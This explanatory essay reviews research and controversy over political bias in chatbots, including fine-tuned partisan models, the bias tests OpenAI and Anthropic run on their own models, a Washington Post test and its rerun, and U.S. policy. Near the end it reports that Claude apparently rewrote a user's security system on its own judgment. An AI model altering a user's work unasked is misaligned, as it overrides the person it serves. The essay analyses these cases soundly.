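Rozado also changed one label at a time in a hiring experiment, which tested gender and order of presentation rather than party. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), he gave 22 models pairs of AI-written CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate was better qualified. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that neither sex had better CVs overall.

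The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, a larger effect and one unrelated to merit. When Rozado hid the names behind neutral labels and balanced which sex got which label, the gender gap disappeared. When models scored one CV at a time, the gap was negligible. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) also found that order effects were mostly stronger than gender effects, but that models favoured the later candidate when the candidates were weaker.

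In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado extended the design to decisions such as mortgages, organ transplants and evictions. Women had a similar advantage when selection was desirable (56.4%), but the choices were close to even when it was undesirable. Ethnicity made almost no difference.

### Three models trained to lean

Rozado built the first RightWingGPT to show how cheaply someone could change a model's politics. He wrote or selected 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers to political questions, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He enlarged the set by using an OpenAI model to rephrase the questions. He then fine-tuned a different OpenAI model, from the GPT-3.5 family, on the enlarged set for less than $300 in computing costs.

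Rozado gave the new model quizzes he had not used in its training, and it consistently scored on the right. Political quizzes cover much the same issues, so this is a limited test of whether the lean carries over to new subjects. In the original post, which Marginal Revolution quotes, he described the target as roughly a mirror image of ChatGPT. The target combined free-market economics with social conservatism and some willingness to trade civil liberties for security.

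For the 2024 study Rozado made three models from GPT-3.5, using much more text:

- LeftWingGPT learned from 34,434 passages, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker.
- RightWingGPT, in a new version, learned from 31,848 passages, including articles from National Review and The American Conservative.
- DepolarizingGPT learned from 14,293 longer passages, many based on the work of a think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, that tries to integrate left and right.

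All three training sets also included answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. On the quizzes, the first two models moved in the intended directions and DepolarizingGPT scored nearer the centre. Rozado says DepolarizingGPT did so mostly by giving moderate answers, whereas base models score near the centre because their left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out.

Fine-tuning can therefore create a political lean, even in a model that already leans the other way. But Rozado deliberately chose partisan examples, so the experiment does not prove that fine-tuning created the lean in ChatGPT or its rivals.

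### Where the lean arises

The five base models in Rozado's 2024 study scored near the centre on the quizzes, but 42% of their replies were invalid. When the script did assign an answer, that answer matched Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time in the sample he checked, compared with 93% for conversational models. With this much noise, the quizzes could easily miss a real political lean.

The results for free text are different. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, the base models leaned mildly left on all three free-text measures. In the European study, the gap in sentiment between left and right was about a quarter to a half as large in base models as in conversational ones. Later training may account for the difference between base and conversational models, but Rozado points out that incoherent writing may hide part of the base models' lean, in which case later training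 might add little.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) have since examined training data directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, they sampled the public training sets of three open models and used language models to classify the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation, so the true imbalance may be larger. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (r = 0.88), and in most cases the base model already showed the pattern. This correlation does not establish cause. The pretraining sets all contained similar stances, so the study could not test whether a model trained on a right-leaning set would turn out differently.

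*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measures perplexity instead of asking models questions. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict a text, and the measure works equally well on base and conversational models. In both types, texts by social democratic parties were the easiest to predict and texts by nationalist and radical right parties were the hardest. Fine-tuning barely changed this pattern, so Lerner and Yvon attribute it to pretraining. Texts by conservative parties were easier to predict than average, and those by parties to the left of the social democrats were close to average, so the pattern is not a simple left lean. A model can also predict a speech easily without tending to express agreement with it.

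*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias, such as whose military action a model rates as justified. In seven pairs of base and conversational models, the bias appeared only after pretraining. But the researchers used forced-choice questions, the format in which the base models Rozado tested gave poor answers. Bias about war may also have a different origin from bias about taxes.

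The most detailed evidence on a single model concerns OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data for several stages of training. Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its main pretraining set, and 6.3 in the first set of fine-tuning examples. However, the fine-tuning set was far smaller, and a lower share of it was political. Both stages could have contributed to a left lean in this model.

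## Press coverage, company tests and government policy

On 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the British opinion website UnHerd reported Rozado's first post of results from the chatbot. The writer, Rob Lownie, repeated Rozado's explanation that the training text probably overrepresents establishment sources, and added that the political lean need not be the work of a malevolent developer. Lownie also retried one of the quiz items Rozado had used, "the freer the market, the freer the people". ChatGPT had disagreed with it in Rozado's test and strongly disagreed in Lownie's. Lownie then asked about other topics, including the origin of Covid-19, and counted ChatGPT's deference to scientists as part of the same problem, whereas Rozado treats questions of evidence separately from questions of value.

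The article in Reason six days later was not independent coverage, because Rozado wrote it himself.

Headlines soon went further than the research. On 20 December UnHerd ran a second article, which quoted Rozado's training-data explanation but called the bias "no accident" in its headline. The article argued that OpenAI's policies also stopped the chatbot from stating politically inconvenient facts. Rozado's quizzes could not show whether that was true, and he does not treat his results as evidence that companies instilled the lean on purpose. Campus Reform, a conservative website about American universities, was more careful. It titled its article *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives*, which was a fair description of the evidence from four quizzes on one chatbot.

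In March 2023 the New York Times covered the fifteen-quiz study and RightWingGPT, the model Rozado had trained to lean right. An excerpt in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems* describes the results as "remarkably consistent across more than a dozen tests". Fourteen of the fifteen quizzes agreed. Wired and Fox News also covered his work that year.

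The 2024 comparison of 24 models circulated more widely, first as a preprint and then in PLOS ONE. The essay *How Chatbots became Political* used the results to argue that companies have little control over their models' politics. Pew's quiz had placed one Meta model among the "Establishment Liberals", another in the "Ambivalent Right", and Grok's "fun mode" among the "Democratic Mainstays". A company steering its models to a chosen position would probably have produced more uniform results. Mind Matters (2024) focused on Rozado's fine-tuning experiments and concluded that a chatbot will "believe" whatever its trainer intends. The experiments show that a trainer can shape a chatbot's political views, but they don't show that OpenAI or Google did so intentionally.

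Some of the attention had little to do with the quality of the research. In a Normal Tech article about a different study of ChatGPT's politics, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "there's a big appetite for papers that confirm users' pre-existing beliefs".

### What Rozado recommends

Rozado wants chatbots to state facts, stay neutral on most normative questions and help users find a range of legitimate views. He also wants independent monitoring of the models. The stakes seem high to him because, as he told Kearns, he expects chatbots to become a main gateway to knowledge.

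In 2024 he also argued for systems that users can customise. Yet he warns that partisan models would polarise society, since people could choose the one that confirms what they already believe. These positions are in some tension, because a user who can set a chatbot's politics can make it agree with them, and the result may differ little from a partisan model.

In an experiment relevant to this warning, University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a standard, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Supporters of both parties were more likely to move towards the views of the biased chatbot they had talked to, even when it opposed their own side. A partisan chatbot can therefore move people towards the other party's views or further towards their own party's, so whether it polarises a country depends on who chooses to use it.

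### The dispute over neutrality

Rozado's recommendation assumes that a chatbot can be neutral, or at least get close. In a 2025 position paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. People disagree about what is neutral, and bias can enter through the training data, the algorithms and the users' own prompts. A midpoint does not solve the problem, because someone has to choose the two positions it lies between. In a 2026 Washington Post article, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul reports a related argument that the middle ground is itself a position and tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger.

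Google's Gemini gave the Post arguments for and against the United States conquering territory for its resources. Some readers may find this admirably balanced, while others may think it gives an idea undeserved respectability. A chatbot that presents "both sides" needs a rule for which ideas count as a side.

Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. For example, a model can decline to answer, set out several reasonable views or disclose its slant. A market with many different models can also offer a balance that no single model achieves. Each approach has a drawback. Refusing to answer leaves the user uninformed, and presenting several reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

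Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, puts more weight on openness. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, she asks companies to make clear what values their systems have. She told Schaul that neutrality is only one value among several and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who helped run the large study of American readers, would let the public judge. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, he and his colleagues found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and that more users trusted those answers. Hall says people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party, which suggests that demand for partisan chatbots may be weaker than Rozado fears.

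Rozado and these critics differ fairly little in practice. He asks for a range of "legitimate" viewpoints, and deciding what is legitimate takes the same kind of judgement that Fisher and colleagues describe. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a score of zero on a quiz as neutral, but a much weaker reason to dismiss his comparisons, because one model can lean further than another even if no model can be perfectly neutral.

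### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Two of the largest developers published their own bias tests in late 2025. Neither company's account names Rozado, but OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass Test, the quiz he has used most prominently, for covering only a small part of how people use chatbots.

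OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through a neutral version, to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the liberal extreme asks about "racist border militarization", while the conservative one begins with the claim that the country "is being invaded". The model replies freely, and GPT-5 thinking, another OpenAI model, grades each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

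- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Unlike a quiz such as the Political Compass, where a model that volunteered moderate opinions on everything would score near the centre, this test would mark that model down for expressing opinions at all. Refusals also count against a model here, whereas Rozado's script repeats the question until the model answers.

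GPT-4o scored 0.107 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The total score combines faults in both directions, so it does not measure how far a model leans left.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. As a hypothetical example, if one reply in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all replies would equal a tenth of the political ones.

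Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests. One request might be for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the tested model scores badly. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for stories, jokes and analysis.

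Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test measures whether a model puts equal effort into requests from either side. A model with a high score could still favour left-wing policies when someone asks for its own view, so these results are compatible with Rozado's findings. A high score also doesn't mean that each reply is balanced. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

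The ranking is less trustworthy than the test's design because Anthropic didn't test the models under the same conditions, and Claude graded its own replies. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation), which tells it to be even-handed. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can change the results appreciably. As a check on Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted replies that sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

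High agreement between AI graders is also weaker evidence than agreement between, say, a Democrat and a Republican. The graders may share the political lean of the models they grade and so miss the same biases, as may the AI labeller in Rozado's free-text studies.

Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's test as a response to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is consistent with that account, but Anthropic had been training Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and had been publishing bias assessments since February 2025, before the administration issued its rules.

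### The federal purchasing rules

President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the second requirement, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

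The White House budget office issued guidance that December telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. It also tells them to get documentation from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, along with a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

The word "intentionally" matters for Rozado's work because his scores could show that a model leans left, but not that anyone meant it to. A vendor could accept all his measurements and still argue that it had complied. The exception for visible judgements also leaves room for a company that discloses its model's values, which is close to what Budak wants.

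The order does not cite Rozado. Its examples are of other failures, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The Manhattan Institute had already raised the subject of federal agencies' AI in its 2023 press release on his findings, but this shows only that the institute and the order shared a concern.

Critics on the left feared that companies would tilt their models to the right to please the government. Brookings warned that government pressure would undermine trust in chatbots, but found in its own tests that only Grok had changed significantly in response to Washington's politics.

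### The Washington Post's test and a rerun

The Post put the issue back in the news in June 2026. Schaul gave six models the 30 political questions from the earlier study of American readers and told each to answer in no more than 30 words. He then read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The test's design comes from Hall and his colleagues. The article mentions earlier academic studies in general terms but does not name Rozado.

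GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on 80% of the questions, and only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides on every other question. *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), from Houston radio station KTRH, said that the leading models "consistently favored left-leaning arguments", which is not true of Gemini.

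Arya's result is surprising because Brookings had found that Pew's quiz placed the model in its most right-wing group. The Post reached the models through their developer interfaces and gave them its own instructions, so it may not have tested quite the same product. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

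A critic then reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the Post's conditions step by step. The figures are the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
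| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit matters because thirty words leave little room for a second side, and a model that has to omit an argument will tend to omit the one it rates as weaker. The other instructions mattered too. One was not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects that the word "essay" led the model to argue a single case, although the differences were too small to be sure.

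The critic calls a question fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The conquest question is an example. Most Republicans also oppose conquest, so a model that argues against it has not taken the Democrats' side. This correction seems fair, though setting the threshold at 30% is also a choice about where legitimate debate ends.

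The lean remained under the better conditions. Counting arguments can miss it, because a model could mention both sides in every answer and still always recommend the left-wing policy. When the critic scored the answers for any preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's favoured the left at least slightly, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of the left-of-centre answers were moderate. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this scoring, with some checks by hand, so the same doubt about shared blind spots applies. Even so, the rerun is better evidence than the Post's headline figures of what an ordinary user would see. It suggests that GPT-5.5 would show a mild preference for the left often, and Claude fairly rarely.

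The Decoder raises a separate objection, that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Rozado's distinction between facts and values would handle the scientific cases but not the human rights ones, because the left and right often disagree about the scope of those rights.

### Vance's speech

On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance said at Samford University in Alabama that the creators of nearly every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics", with the possible exception of Elon Musk. Without accountability, he said, the other creators will build their worldview into every answer, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He called this a threat to free speech and urged Congress to pass protections.

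His reported remarks do not mention Rozado or any study. His one example was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama* (2026), which compares news coverage, notes that outlets repeated the story without further detail, so there is no way to tell what the homeowner asked for or why Claude did it.

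Rozado's results support Vance's claim that most models lean left, but not his explanation for it. Grok's answers are evidence against that explanation. If a model's politics came from its owner, Musk's Grok should lean right, but it gave the Post more left-only answers than right-only ones.

Four days after the speech, Parker Molloy replied in the New Republic. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Musk is "the one guy who's been caught doing it". The Post's results give this some support. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Musk's public stance, and The Decoder infers that someone had intervened on that topic. The inference is plausible, but it rests on an unusual answer from a model that leaned left elsewhere. Molloy's headline also goes too far in calling the complaint of liberal bias a "con". Vance may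 have no evidence of a plot, but researchers with no stake in his argument have found the lean in their tests.
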